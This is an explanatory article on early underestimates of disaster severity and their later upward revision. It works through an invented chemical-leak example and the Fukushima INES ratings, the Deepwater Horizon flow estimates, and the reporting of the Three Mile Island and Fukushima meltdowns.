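# Early underestimates of disaster severity and their later upward revision

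## Severity ratings and what an upward revision shows

Officials usually state how severe a disaster is within hours or days, and some of those first statements turn out far too low. In March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi power plant at level 4 on the seven-level international scale. A month later, it raised the rating to level 7, the highest. In April 2010, the US Coast Guard and the oil company BP estimated that the well beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico was leaking up to 1,000 barrels of oil a day. The government's final estimate was 62,000 barrels a day.

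A severity figure can rise even when the first one was right, for example because a fire has spread or because an agency has begun to count three fires as one. Telling these cases apart from early underestimates requires a few terms and some care about dates.

### Estimates, ratings and bounds

Suppose a storage tank at a chemical works springs a leak, and firefighters watching from behind a cordon estimate it at 200 litres an hour. This is a *severity estimate*, a number for the size of an event. In other disasters, the number might be deaths or barrels a day. The county has a four-level scale for chemical leaks, and level 2 covers 100 to 1,000 litres an hour, so the firefighters report a level 2 leak. This is a *severity rating*, the level an event receives on a defined scale by stated criteria. Nobody has been near the valve yet, and the duty officer warns that the level may change. The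 level is therefore a *provisional rating*, one that remains open to revision while evidence is still coming in.

Fukushima's rating rose from 4 to 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which experts drew up in 1990 for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the scale's designers intended severity to rise about tenfold with each level. The move from 4 to 7 was therefore nominally a thousandfold increase in rated severity.

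The IAEA wants ratings published quickly to limit speculation. When details are missing, it recommends a provisional rating, followed by a final one with an explanation of any difference. If a large release is possible but has not yet happened, it expects the provisional rating to reflect only what has occurred so far. Under this rule, the rating has to rise if the accident gets worse.

At the tank, crews pump 300 litres of the chemical out of a drain in the first hour. This is a *lower bound* on the hourly leak, meaning that the true figure cannot be lower but may be far higher, since most of the liquid may have gone somewhere else. It rules out the estimate of 200.

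The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Flow Rate Group Provides Preliminary Best Estimate Of Oil Flowing* (2010) describes a similar calculation by US government scientists in the Gulf. A tube in the broken pipe was collecting oil at a metered rate of 8,000 barrels a day. The scientists added a tenth for oil they could see escaping past the tube, then the flow from a second leak, and arrived at a minimum of 11,000 barrels a day, more than twice the official figure at the time. Strictly, only the metered 8,000 was a lower bound, because the additions depended on judgment, including about whether the second leak was mostly gas or oil.

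Ratings can also be stated as lower bounds. *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), IAEA guidance that followed Fukushima, reviews what could have been said about the accident in its first days. The loss of cooling alone put it at level 3, but nobody knew the state of the fuel or the size of the release, so any rating up to level 7 remained possible. In such cases the agency suggests saying "at least Level 3", so that listeners know the rating may rise and don't take level 3 as a best guess.

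The next morning, engineers reach the leaking tank's valve and settle on a final estimate of 3,000 litres an hour. The *revision factor* is the final estimate divided by the first official one. It is 15 for this leak and 62 for the Deepwater Horizon spill.

### Why a figure goes up

The IAEA asks countries that revise a provisional rating to say whether the accident has developed further, new information about an unchanged accident has come in, or analysts have refined their assessment. The last two reasons both amount to better evidence. The agency's list omits two other possible reasons: someone changed what counts as one event, or someone knew more than they said.

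A severity rating may be revised upward because the disaster grew, even if the first rating was correct. For example, a grass fire covers 2 hectares at noon, and the fire brigade rates it level 1. The wind picks up, 400 hectares are burning by evening, and the brigade raises the rating to level 3. The revision factor is 200, but the noon rating was correct because it described the fire as it was then. Not foreseeing the wind could be considered a forecasting error, but not a rating error.

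The tank has a much smaller revision factor, but its first figure was already wrong when it was recorded. At noon the firefighters wrote down a loss of 200 litres an hour, when the tank was losing 3,000. This is *underclassification*, which means giving an event a rating or estimate below its severity at the time.

So the size of a revision factor does not measure the size of an error. As long as the final estimate is right and the unit of counting stays the same, the factor splits into two parts:

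revision factor = (true size at the first date ÷ first estimate) × (final size ÷ true size at the first date)

The left-hand part is underclassification and the right-hand part is growth. The product is 1 × 200 for the fire and 15 × 1 for the tank. If the tank had been losing 1,000 litres an hour at noon and 3,000 by the next morning, the product would still be 15, but it would be 5 × 3, and only the 5 would be due to error in the first estimate.

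In the Gulf, the growth part was below 1. The final estimates, in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Scientific Teams Refine Estimates of Oil Flow from BP's Well* (2010), show that the flow fell from 62,000 barrels a day at the start to 53,000 just before engineers closed the well in July, because the reservoir was running down. The leak shrank by about a seventh while the official estimate rose. The figures are uncertain by about 10 percent either way, but no part of the rise from 1,000 barrels a day came from a growing leak.

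The last increase in Fukushima's rating, to level 7, also came mainly from better evidence. The economy ministry (METI), which then housed the regulator, explained in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) that new calculations of the total radioactive release had reached the range for level 7. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan wrote in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident* (2011) that nothing had changed at the plant at the time and that radiation around it was gradually falling. The society was trying to correct what it feared was public misunderstanding, and METI acknowledged that radioactive material was still escaping, but the two accounts agree that the higher rating mainly reflected better evidence.

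The revision also changed how the accidents were counted. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reported that the new level 7 rating treated the accidents at reactors 1, 2 and 3 as a single event, whereas each had previously been rated level 5 separately. Combining them raises the rating even if no accident was worse than first thought, and a rating that was correct under the old way of counting is not underclassification. But this change cannot explain the whole increase, because three accidents together are at most three times as severe as the worst of them, which is not enough to raise the rating two levels on a scale with tenfold steps.

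An upward revision can also reflect knowledge that someone held back. BP pleaded guilty in 2013 to obstructing Congress, among other crimes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the company admitted that a senior executive had withheld data that contradicted its public estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, and had manipulated internal estimates to understate the flow. BP's engineers were getting significantly higher results at the time. But a jury acquitted David Rainey, the executive charged over the figures, of lying to investigators in June 2015, as Abou-Sabe (2015) reported in *Former BP exec acquitted on charges of lying to investigators*. His lawyers had called the low number an honest mistake. The judge had dismissed a separate obstruction charge earlier that week.

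An event can be rated too low because the evidence is poor or because someone withholds what they know. In both cases, it was already worse than the official figure. The two problems need different remedies, because better instruments don't help when a company withholds its readings.

### What was knowable on the day

An event is underclassified when the figure issued for it understates its severity. This does not by itself show that the people who issued the figure made an error. Deciding that requires knowing when they made the judgment, what evidence existed at the time and who held it, and what a competent assessor with that evidence would have concluded.

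The estimate of 200 litres an hour for the tank was 15 times too low, but the size of the error doesn't show whether anyone was at fault. If spray hid the valve and the tank had no gauge, the estimate may have been a fair reading of poor evidence. If a gauge on the far wall showed the contents dropping and nobody checked it, the firefighters made an avoidable error. If the works manager had read the gauge and kept quiet, the manager was at fault.

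Seismologists knowingly accept the risk that their first figure will be too low. The earthquake that set off the Fukushima accident had a first magnitude of 7.9 and a final one of 9.0. IRIS, a US consortium of seismology institutions, explains that the US Geological Survey and the Pacific tsunami centres issue the first magnitude within minutes, before the seismic waves have reached many stations, to give people on the coast as much warning as possible. When the 7.9 was issued, instruments had not yet recorded much of the data that would correct it.

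The Court of Appeal of England and Wales faced the same question about a medical disaster in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two men were left paralysed from the waist down after spinal anaesthetics in October 1947, because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist had checked the ampoules, but it was only in 1951 that a textbook first drew the British profession's attention to invisible cracks. The court found no negligence. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The judges had to establish what was known at the time of the accident, and judging a first estimate of a disaster likewise requires establishing what was known when it was made.

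People find it hard to set aside what they know about an outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 psychology paper reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), students read short accounts of unfamiliar historical and clinical events, each with four possible outcomes. Some also read that one particular outcome had happened. In all 24 comparisons, these students gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students who had not read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a further experiment, students who knew the outcome had to answer as if they did not, and they overestimated what they would have known.

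FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this work, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) successfully replicated a related effect in a large study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Their 692 participants judged medical decisions and rated the same decision worse when it ended in failure, a large difference of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, though the estimate for that group is less precise.

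People who already know the figure of 62,000 barrels a day therefore find it hard to judge the earlier figure of 1,000 fairly, and a dated record of the evidence helps. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, provides one for the Gulf spill. The staff found that the 1,000 figure had apparently come from BP without supporting documentation. On 27 April, while it was still the official figure, John Amos of the monitoring group SkyTruth used public satellite images to estimate the leak at 5,000 to 20,000 barrels a day. Nobody could yet have established the 62,000 figure, which drew on pressure readings from a cap that engineers fitted in July. It is fair to criticise the first estimate for being at least five times too low on the evidence then available, which is a serious error, but not for missing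 the later figure by a factor of 62.

### What depends on the rating

Dates also matter because people act on a rating while it stands. On the invented county scale, level 2 calls for a duty chemist and a second fire engine. Level 3, for leaks above 1,000 litres an hour, calls for the neighbouring brigades and a stay-indoors message to every phone within two kilometres. The tank was at level 3 from noon, but the town got only the chemist and the second fire engine, and nobody told nearby residents to stay indoors.

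Real systems do not always tie the response so closely to the rating. The IAEA advises against using INES to decide on emergency action, because protective measures must be taken ahead of events and INES rates events after they happen. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, does not require plants to use INES when they classify events or notify off-site authorities. An INES level mainly affects what the press and the public believe about an accident. The IAEA warns that frequent changes of rating may give the impression that nobody has the situation under control. An agency that worries about this has a reason to keep a low rating even when it is inaccurate.

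In the Gulf, officials insisted that the low estimates never limited the response, because they had planned for the worst case from the beginning. The National Commission's staff were still checking this claim when they wrote. They could not conclude that the official numbers had harmed the clean-up, since worst-case figures close to the real flow had reached responders within days, but they left open whether those numbers had hindered efforts to stop the leak at the seabed. The Secretary of Homeland Security declared a Spill of National Significance, which cleared the way for a national commander, the day after the estimate rose to 5,000 barrels. This timing is weak evidence that the official figure mattered at the top of government.

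The government did not disclose the worst-case figures behind its plans and gave the public low estimates. Independent scientists published much higher ones, and the first reached the national press within days. The staff treated the resulting loss of trust as a harm in itself. People who stop believing officials about the size of a leak may also stop believing them when they say the beaches and seafood are safe.

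## Ratings that depend on measured releases: Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded electrical rooms and seawater pumps at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors lost all cooling. Over the next month Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), rated the accident at level 4, then level 5, then level 7. Unlike the first two ratings, the level 7 rating required an estimate of how much radioactive material had escaped from the plant.

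### How INES sets a level

INES calls events at levels 1 to 3 incidents and events at levels 4 to 7 accidents. Assessors check an event against three sets of criteria, and the highest result becomes the rating. Under the IAEA manual, failed safety systems alone can raise the rating no higher than level 3. Damaged reactor fuel can raise it to level 4 if more than about 0.1 percent of the core's radioactive material escapes from the fuel, and to level 5 if more than a few percent of the fuel melts. The third set of criteria covers harm to people and the environment. For large accidents, it relies mainly on the amount of radioactive material released, because a successful evacuation keeps radiation doses low even when the release is large.

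| Level | Name | Release to the air (terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent) | Expected protective action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | tens to about 500 | Probably none beyond local food controls |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | about 500 to 5,000 | Probably some, such as local sheltering or evacuation |
| 6 | Serious accident | about 5,000 to 50,000 | Sheltering and evacuation very likely |
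| 7 | Major accident | above about 50,000 | Sheltering and evacuation very likely, with health effects over a wide area |

A terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion radioactive decays a second. Reactors release a mixture of substances, so assessors convert each one into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose. One becquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131, and noble gases are not counted. The boundaries between ratings are deliberately approximate because early estimates of a release can only be approximate.

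A melted core therefore raises a reactor accident only to level 5. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is rated at that level, although little radioactive material left the site. The only criterion for level 7 is the size of the release. A level 6 rating can also be based on a few tens of people receiving lethal doses, but nothing like that happened at Fukushima. Without a release estimate, NISA could not properly rate the accident above level 5.

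The country where an accident happens assigns the rating, and the IAEA circulates it to the other members. The scale is meant to give engineers, journalists and the public a common idea of how serious an event is. All three Fukushima ratings were provisional. METI planned to set the official level only after an expert panel had reviewed the accident and after the plant's operator had dealt with its causes.

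### Three ratings in a month

The first rating came on 12 March, the day after the tsunami. By that evening, Japan had rated the event at reactor unit 1 as level 4, according to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011). *Radiation Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4* (Dalton, 2011) linked the rating to radiation above the legal limit at the plant's boundary and noted that Japan's report to the IAEA contained no measurements.

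An estimated 170,000 people had by then left the area within 20 kilometres of the plant. This did not by itself rule out the rating, even though accidents at that level should require little more than food controls under the manual. Assessors are meant to ignore the scale of the emergency response, which may be precautionary. In one of the manual's worked examples, police clear everyone from within 2 kilometres of a plant after a level 4 accident.

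Many accounts omit this first rating. Even NucNet, which had published Dalton's notice, wrote on 12 April that NISA had initially rated the accident at level 5. The mistake is easy to make because METI's announcement that day listed the ratings only from 18 March onward.

France's nuclear safety authority, the ASN, disagreed with the level 4 rating almost at once. On 14 March its president, André-Claude Lacoste, rated the accident at least level 5 and possibly level 6, according to The Jerusalem Post's *French nuclear agency rates Japan accident 5 or 6*. The ASN was using data that Japan had supplied. A day later, while NISA was still at level 4, Lacoste settled on level 6, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *French nuclear agency now rates Japan accident at 6*. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fukushima après le séisme et le tsunami* attributes the level 6 rating to damage to the containment around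 reactor 2 and a fire by the pool of used fuel at reactor 4.

The French rating was closer to the final one, but it did not follow strictly from the INES criteria. Lacoste was judging the accident's severity by the state of the plant, and the scale does not allow this above level 5. A cracked containment and a fire suggest that a great deal of radioactive material is escaping, but they do not show how much.

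On 18 March NISA rated units 1, 2 and 3 at level 5 each, and the loss of cooling at unit 4's fuel pool at level 3. NISA based the three level 5 ratings on core damage, according to the IAEA's log. For unit 1, which it raised from level 4, NISA also cited a dose rate above 0.5 millisieverts an hour at the site boundary, as reported in Dalton's *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (2011).

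In *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, David Albright and Christina Walrond of the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, objected to the split. They argued that material from several reactor buildings poses a single hazard to the people living nearby, so the accident needed one rating. They put it at level 6.

NISA adopted a single rating on 12 April, when it moved the three reactors together to level 7.

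### The release calculation

NISA's estimate began inside the plant. A government-funded safety organisation modelled what had happened in the reactors, and NISA used the results to calculate how much had reached the air. It arrived at 1.3×10^17 becquerels of iodine-131 and 6.1×10^15 of caesium-137. METI's notice sets out the conversion:

1.3×10^17 + (40 × 6.1×10^15) = 3.7×10^17 becquerels, or 370,000 TBq

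Caesium made up less than a twentieth of the becquerels but about two-thirds of the converted total. That total was about seven times the level 7 threshold.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, worked backward from measurements in the surrounding environment, using wind simulations to calculate how much had left the plant. Its figures convert to 6.3×10^17 becquerels, 1.7 times NISA's total. Nearly all of the difference came from caesium, of which the commission estimated about twice as much. The two totals agree well for first estimates made by largely different methods, and both are well inside level 7.

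The estimates continued to rise. NISA revised its figures after the operator, TEPCO, handed over plant data from the first hours of the accident. The new values appear in the chapter *Discharge of Radioactive Materials to the Environment* of Japan's June 2011 report to the IAEA. TEPCO later published a higher iodine estimate of its own. The table lists all of these estimates in TBq, using the same conversion.

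| Estimate | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Converted total | Multiple of the level 7 threshold | Share of Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA, April 2011 | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 | 7 | 7% |
| Safety Commission, April 2011 | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 | 13 | 12% |
| NISA, June 2011 | 160,000 | 15,000 | 760,000 | 15 | 15% |
| TEPCO, later | 500,000 | 10,000 | 900,000 | 18 | 17% |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 | 104 | 100% |

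These totals cover only releases to the air. In the first days of April, water leaking from unit 2 carried an estimated 4,700 TBq into the sea. INES has no standard conversion for releases to water, and its guidance is to judge them by the doses people receive.

### Why level 7 took a month

The rating rose from level 4 partly because the accident itself got worse. The release had only begun on 12 March. Unit 3 vented gas the next day, and readings near the plant rose from about 1 millisievert an hour on 12 March to about 12 on 15 March. Such readings depend heavily on the wind, but World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) also places the most serious release to the air around 15 March and says releases generally declined afterwards. The accident may not have reached level 7 when NISA first rated it.

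By 18 March, the total release had almost certainly crossed the threshold for level 7. Crossing it required only about a seventh of the total that NISA estimated in April, and the worst release had occurred three days earlier. The level 5 ratings were therefore too low, probably by two levels.

Officials were slow to acknowledge the meltdowns, and the rating took six days to rise from level 4 to level 5. Missing release data contributed little to the delay, because level 5 required only a judgment that more than a few percent of a core had melted.

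Release data matter much more for the next 25 days. Hidehiko Nishiyama of NISA blamed a delay in getting reliable monitoring data, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl*. Japan's report to the IAEA supports this. The government's SPEEDI computer system was designed to predict where a radioactive plume would go and what doses it would give, but it required data on the amount of radioactive material leaving the reactors, which the plant's instruments could not supply. On 16 March the Safety Commission began trying to estimate that amount from dust samples, and it published its first dose estimates on 23 March.

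This explanation doesn't easily cover all 25 days. The commission had to estimate the release before it could estimate doses, so it had at least a partial figure by 23 March. NISA didn't need a precise one, because the accident would still have been at the level 7 threshold if its April total had been seven times too high. But even on 12 April, the Nuclear Safety Commission of Japan wrote in its notice on the size of the release, *福島第一原子力発電所から大気中への放射性核種（ヨウ素131、セシウム137）の放出総量の推定的試算値について* (2011), that it considered an accurate estimate difficult. A rough figure from three weeks earlier would have been even less reliable, and might have justified "at least level 5" more readily than level 7.

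By NISA's own figures, at least one reactor belonged at level 7 by itself, so rating the reactors separately did less to keep the level down than it might seem. If three reactors released 370,000 TBq in total, at least one released a third or more. That is at least 123,000 TBq, more than twice the level 7 threshold. Even if the fuel pool at unit 4 was a fourth source, the largest share would still be more than 92,000 TBq, which is also above the threshold.

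The practical effect of rating each reactor separately may have been larger. Dust samples taken downwind measure the whole site's release but don't show which reactor it came from. In its level 7 notification, which the Dutch nuclear archive Laka reproduces, NISA acknowledged that it could not specify the amount from each reactor. Japan's June report could not fully separate unit 2's release on 15 March from the effects of an explosion at unit 4 at about the same time. Separate ratings required a breakdown that nobody could provide, while a rating for the whole site required only the total. It is unclear how many days of delay this caused.

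The evidence that NISA was reluctant to raise its rating is circumstantial. The ASN saw grounds for level 5 in Japan's own data four days before NISA did, which suggests that NISA was at least very cautious. But the ASN was commenting on another country's accident and risked little by guessing high, while NISA was following a scale that bases provisional ratings on what has already happened. NISA could have issued the same ratings on the same dates simply by applying this rule strictly. Reluctance may explain some of the delay, especially before 18 March, but the sequence of ratings cannot prove that it did.

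### One level for two unequal accidents

The Level 7 rating gave Fukushima the same rating as Chernobyl, until then the only accident at that level. METI anticipated the comparison and stated near the top of its announcement that the release was about 10 percent of Chernobyl's. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan mainly argued that nothing had changed at the plant in April, but it also stressed the difference in size.

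The headline of UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011) compares Fukushima with Chernobyl without qualification, but the article quotes an IAEA official who called the two accidents "very different". At Chernobyl a reactor exploded while producing power, and a graphite fire then burned for days and carried radioactive material high into the atmosphere. At Fukushima the reactors had shut down when the earthquake struck, and the releases came over several days, which gave the authorities time to move people away.

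The arithmetic supports the objection that level 7 misleads. Everywhere else on the scale, a tenfold difference in severity is supposed to change the level. By the April estimates, Chernobyl released 8 to 14 times as much as Fukushima, yet both are rated level 7. If the tenfold steps continued, level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would then be at level 9, and Fukushima would be at level 7 on NISA's April figure or level 8 on the commission's. The scale's designers had wanted to separate lesser accidents clearly from Chernobyl, but they set the level 7 threshold at about a hundredth of Chernobyl's release and added no higher level.

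Fukushima's release was estimated at about a tenth of Chernobyl's. This was a good reason to publish the release figure next to the level, as METI did, but a poor reason to have kept Fukushima at a lower level. The manual associates level 7 with lasting contamination and protective measures over a wide area, which matched conditions in Japan. On 11 April, the day before the new rating, the government announced further evacuations beyond 20 kilometres, in places where people could receive more than 20 millisieverts within a year, according to the IAEA's log. The Atomic Energy Society overreached when it inferred from the one-tenth figure that the environmental impact was "quite small", because a tenth of Chernobyl's release is still about ten times the level 7 threshold.

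TEPCO's later estimate is more than double NISA's April total. The rating stayed at 7, because INES has no higher level.

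## Damage that must be inferred: reactor core meltdowns

During a reactor accident, crews can sample radioactive material that has escaped, but they cannot look at the fuel inside, which sits behind steel and concrete in radiation that would kill an inspector. Engineers have to infer the core's condition from temperatures, pressures, water levels and radiation readings. Almost any single sign of severe damage could also have a milder explanation, such as a faulty gauge. Five years after the Fukushima accident, nobody had yet seen inside the reactors, according to *検証結果報告書* (田中, 佐々木 and 長﨑, 2016), a report by three lawyers whom TEPCO had appointed to examine its reporting of the accident.

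### How a core melts

A reactor core consists of thin metal tubes filled with pellets of uranium fuel. Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had 36,816 of these fuel rods, each about 3.7 metres long, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, the inquiry President Carter set up. Water flows between the rods and carries their heat away.

In an emergency, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. Radioactive material already in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6 percent of what the reactor produced before shutdown. If nobody replaces the cooling water, it boils away and leaves the top of the core surrounded by steam, which cools it less well than water.

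At about 1,200°C the tubes, or cladding, begin to react with the steam, producing hydrogen and more heat, and radioactive gas escapes from the damaged rods. The pellets melt at about 2,870°C and release far more of this gas. Molten fuel may then fall to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel and melt through it. According to TEPCO's accident guide for Fukushima, if cooling failed immediately after shutdown, core damage would begin about an hour after the fuel was exposed, and the pellets would begin to melt about an hour after that.

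"Core damage" can mean anything from split fuel tubes to a pool of molten fuel. Both show up outside the reactor as heat, hydrogen and radiation.

### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps at unit 2 stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The system lost more than a third of its water in the first 100 minutes.

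The operators thought the valve had shut because a light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open it was off.

The operators also thought the reactor had plenty of water, because the level was rising in the pressuriser, a connected tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. The level was rising because steam bubbles forming in the reactor were pushing water into the tank, even as the core ran short. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because pressure would then be hard to control. Within about five minutes they shut down one emergency pump and throttled another, cutting the flow of fresh water from about 3,800 litres a minute to under 400. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the pumps alone.

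There was evidence against both beliefs. Under one emergency procedure, a temperature of 93°C in the drain pipe below the valve meant that the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 110°C, and the recorded temperatures reached 141°C. But the pipe usually ran hot because one of the valves leaked slightly, and Zewe had seen readings close to the limit before. He thought the extra heat was left over from the valve's brief opening. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building, the concrete structure around the reactor. Soon after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators switched the pumps off to protect them.

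### The first day's signs of core damage

Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22, but the operators did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core stood above the water. Later calculations put parts of the core at 1,900 to 2,200°C or more.

Radiation alarms were now going off across the plant, and Gary Miller, the station manager, declared a general emergency at 7:24. By about 8:00 he accepted that some fuel was damaged, but he later told the Commission that he still had not really believed the core had been "uncovered to a substantial degree".

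Temperature sensors called thermocouples gave more direct evidence from inside the core. Some read about 1,400°C, the melting point of their own materials, or higher. Miller discounted these readings as unreliable, partly because other thermocouples in the same core read very low. Although it was reasonable to doubt sensors reading temperatures at which they should have melted, the low readings were, if anything, more suspect, because thermocouples of this kind that have failed badly tend to give no reading or a very low, erratic one.

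At 1:50 p.m. hydrogen exploded inside the containment building. People in the control room heard a thud and thought a ventilation damper had slammed shut. A chart recorder registered a pressure spike of 28 pounds per square inch. Michael Ross, an operations supervisor, examined the chart within a minute or two, and later told the Commission that "we kind of wrote it off" as a possible instrument malfunction. Nobody recognised that there had been an explosion until late the next day.

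Each sign could be explained without core damage, but the explanations were much less convincing together. That morning, pipes carrying water out of the reactor had also passed 370°C, too hot for water to stay liquid at the plant's pressure. If an undamaged core had a one-in-ten chance of producing each of the three signs (hot pipes, extreme thermocouple readings and a pressure spike) through some fault, and the faults were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. Steam and radiation can disable several instruments at once, so the real odds were less extreme, but three separate malfunctions were still an unlikely explanation.

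The question of whether the company should have reported the thermocouple readings and the spike became an enforcement matter and led to the NRC's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island*. The same question arose over a calculated dose rate of 10 to 40 roentgens an hour in the nearby town of Goldsboro, a level that would have been dangerous within hours. A survey team there detected no radiation that morning. The calculation was wrong, which helps explain why the staff did not trust the other alarming inferences.

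The operators had good reason to misread the accident in its first hours. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes, and Craig Faust, one of the operators, said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. George Kunder, the unit's technical superintendent, had never seen the pressuriser level so high while pressure was low, and the crew had not met that combination in simulator training. The Commission held their training partly responsible for turning a minor event into a serious one. Misreading the accident was harder to excuse by the afternoon, when the managers knew that fuel was damaged and had more people to help them interpret a pressure spike.

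### Six years to find the melted fuel

Engineers first saw the Three Mile Island core in July 1982, when they lowered an underwater camera into the reactor vessel. The damage was far greater than expected, according to Dickinson College, which keeps an archive on the accident.

The pictures did not show whether the uranium fuel had melted. Earlier studies had indicated only that some metal parts had melted. The first public disclosure of melted fuel came in February 1985, almost six years after the accident, and critics of the industry said it meant the accident had been worse than people had believed.

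The estimates changed again in March 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *70% of TMI Core Melted in Accident, Scientist Estimates* reported that Donald McPherson, the government scientist overseeing the clean-up, estimated that as much as 70 percent of the material in the core had turned to liquid. Only 5 to 10 percent of the fuel had itself melted, at about 2,800°C. Perhaps 60 percent had begun to liquefy at about 1,700°C, since hot fuel can dissolve in molten cladding well below its own melting point. Estimates of how much had melted therefore depended on whether they counted this dissolved fuel. The plant's owner refused to give any figure. The accepted figure is now about half the core.

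The damage did not grow while these estimates changed, because the core had stopped melting in 1979. The final figure is lower than McPherson's maximum, so better evidence did not raise every estimate.

### What TEPCO had calculated by 15 March 2011

Japanese law required the head of a nuclear plant to notify national and local governments of certain emergencies, including "core melt", but set no numerical threshold for it. Officials had given up on a common threshold because reactor designs differ, and each company set its own. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, set its threshold at 5 percent core damage, which staff were to calculate from gamma radiation inside the containment vessel.

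田中 and colleagues explain that the threshold is based on radioactive noble gases trapped in the fuel. If every tube in the core burst but no pellet melted, at most about 2 percent of these gases would escape, so radiation high enough to indicate a 5 percent release would mean that pellets were melting. The threshold was meant to be high enough to rule out burst tubes alone but low enough to give early warning.

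The tsunami had cut power to the radiation monitors, so the plant's staff could not read them until 14 March. The first reading used for reactor 1 was 164 sieverts an hour, enough to give a person a lethal dose in about two minutes. All three reactors were soon far over the threshold.

| Reactor | When staff found it over 5 percent | Estimated core damage | When most of the fuel had fallen, by TEPCO's analysis in May |
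|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 March, about 7 a.m. | 55% | 12 March, about 6:50 a.m. |
| 2 | 15 March, about 3:30 p.m. | 35% | 15 March, about 8 p.m., if the water gauge was wrong |
| 3 | 14 March, shortly before 5 a.m. | 30% | 14 March, about 3 a.m., if the water gauge was wrong |

Even these figures were probably too low. Staff estimated that 55 percent of reactor 1's fuel rods were damaged, and a day later the estimate was 70 percent. According to the later analysis, most of the reactor's fuel had already been lying at the bottom of the vessel for two days when staff made the first estimate. The percentages refer to damaged rods, not melted fuel, but a core in that state can have few intact rods left.

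The plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, passed the percentages to the authorities promptly. He did not add that they amounted to "core melt", although he named the legal category in his notices about other emergencies. NISA, the regulator, thus had evidence of melting on 14 March, so a lack of data on the cores cannot explain why it did not raise its rating to level 5 until four days later.

### Two months without the word

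In the first days, both TEPCO and NISA publicly acknowledged that fuel might be melting. On 12 March, a NISA official came close to confirming it at a press conference. By that evening, NISA had assigned the briefings to someone else, who avoided the term "meltdown". TEPCO's staff concluded that the official had been replaced for saying too much.

TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, visited the prime minister's office on 13 March. The next evening, in an internal video conference, vice-president Sakae Muto spoke of fuel that would "melt" within two hours, and a senior colleague said that reactors 1 and 3 were in core melt. At a press conference afterwards, a press officer handed Muto a handwritten note reading "core melt" and whispered that the prime minister's office did not want him to use the words. Television cameras recorded the exchange. The press officer told the lawyers that the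 instruction had come from Shimizu.

田中 and colleagues inferred that Shimizu believed the prime minister's office had asked for caution. They could not establish who had asked or in what words, and Shimizu's memory had faded. Naoto Kan, then prime minister, denied giving any such direction, according to *DPJ leaders deny urging cover-up of Fukushima meltdown*. Yukio Edano, then chief cabinet secretary, also denied it and questioned the timing of the report, which came out a month before an election, according to IEN's *Japan lawmaker denies pressuring Tepco not to say meltdown*. A later joint inquiry by TEPCO and Niigata Prefecture, which hosts another TEPCO plant, concluded that Shimizu had acted on his own judgment. The instruction to Muto is well documented, but the evidence that it began with politicians is weak.

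Government pressure over the wording is better documented for April. On 10 April a TEPCO team recorded an instruction from the economy minister to say "melting of fuel pellets" instead of "core melt", because the latter suggested that the whole core had melted. On 18 April NISA defined "core damage" as broken cladding without melted pellets, and said that pellets had melted in all three reactors. Two days later TEPCO was still using "core damage" for both broken cladding and fuel that had leaked out of it, so its use of the term, unlike NISA's, did not rule out melting. TEPCO said it could not confirm any melting.

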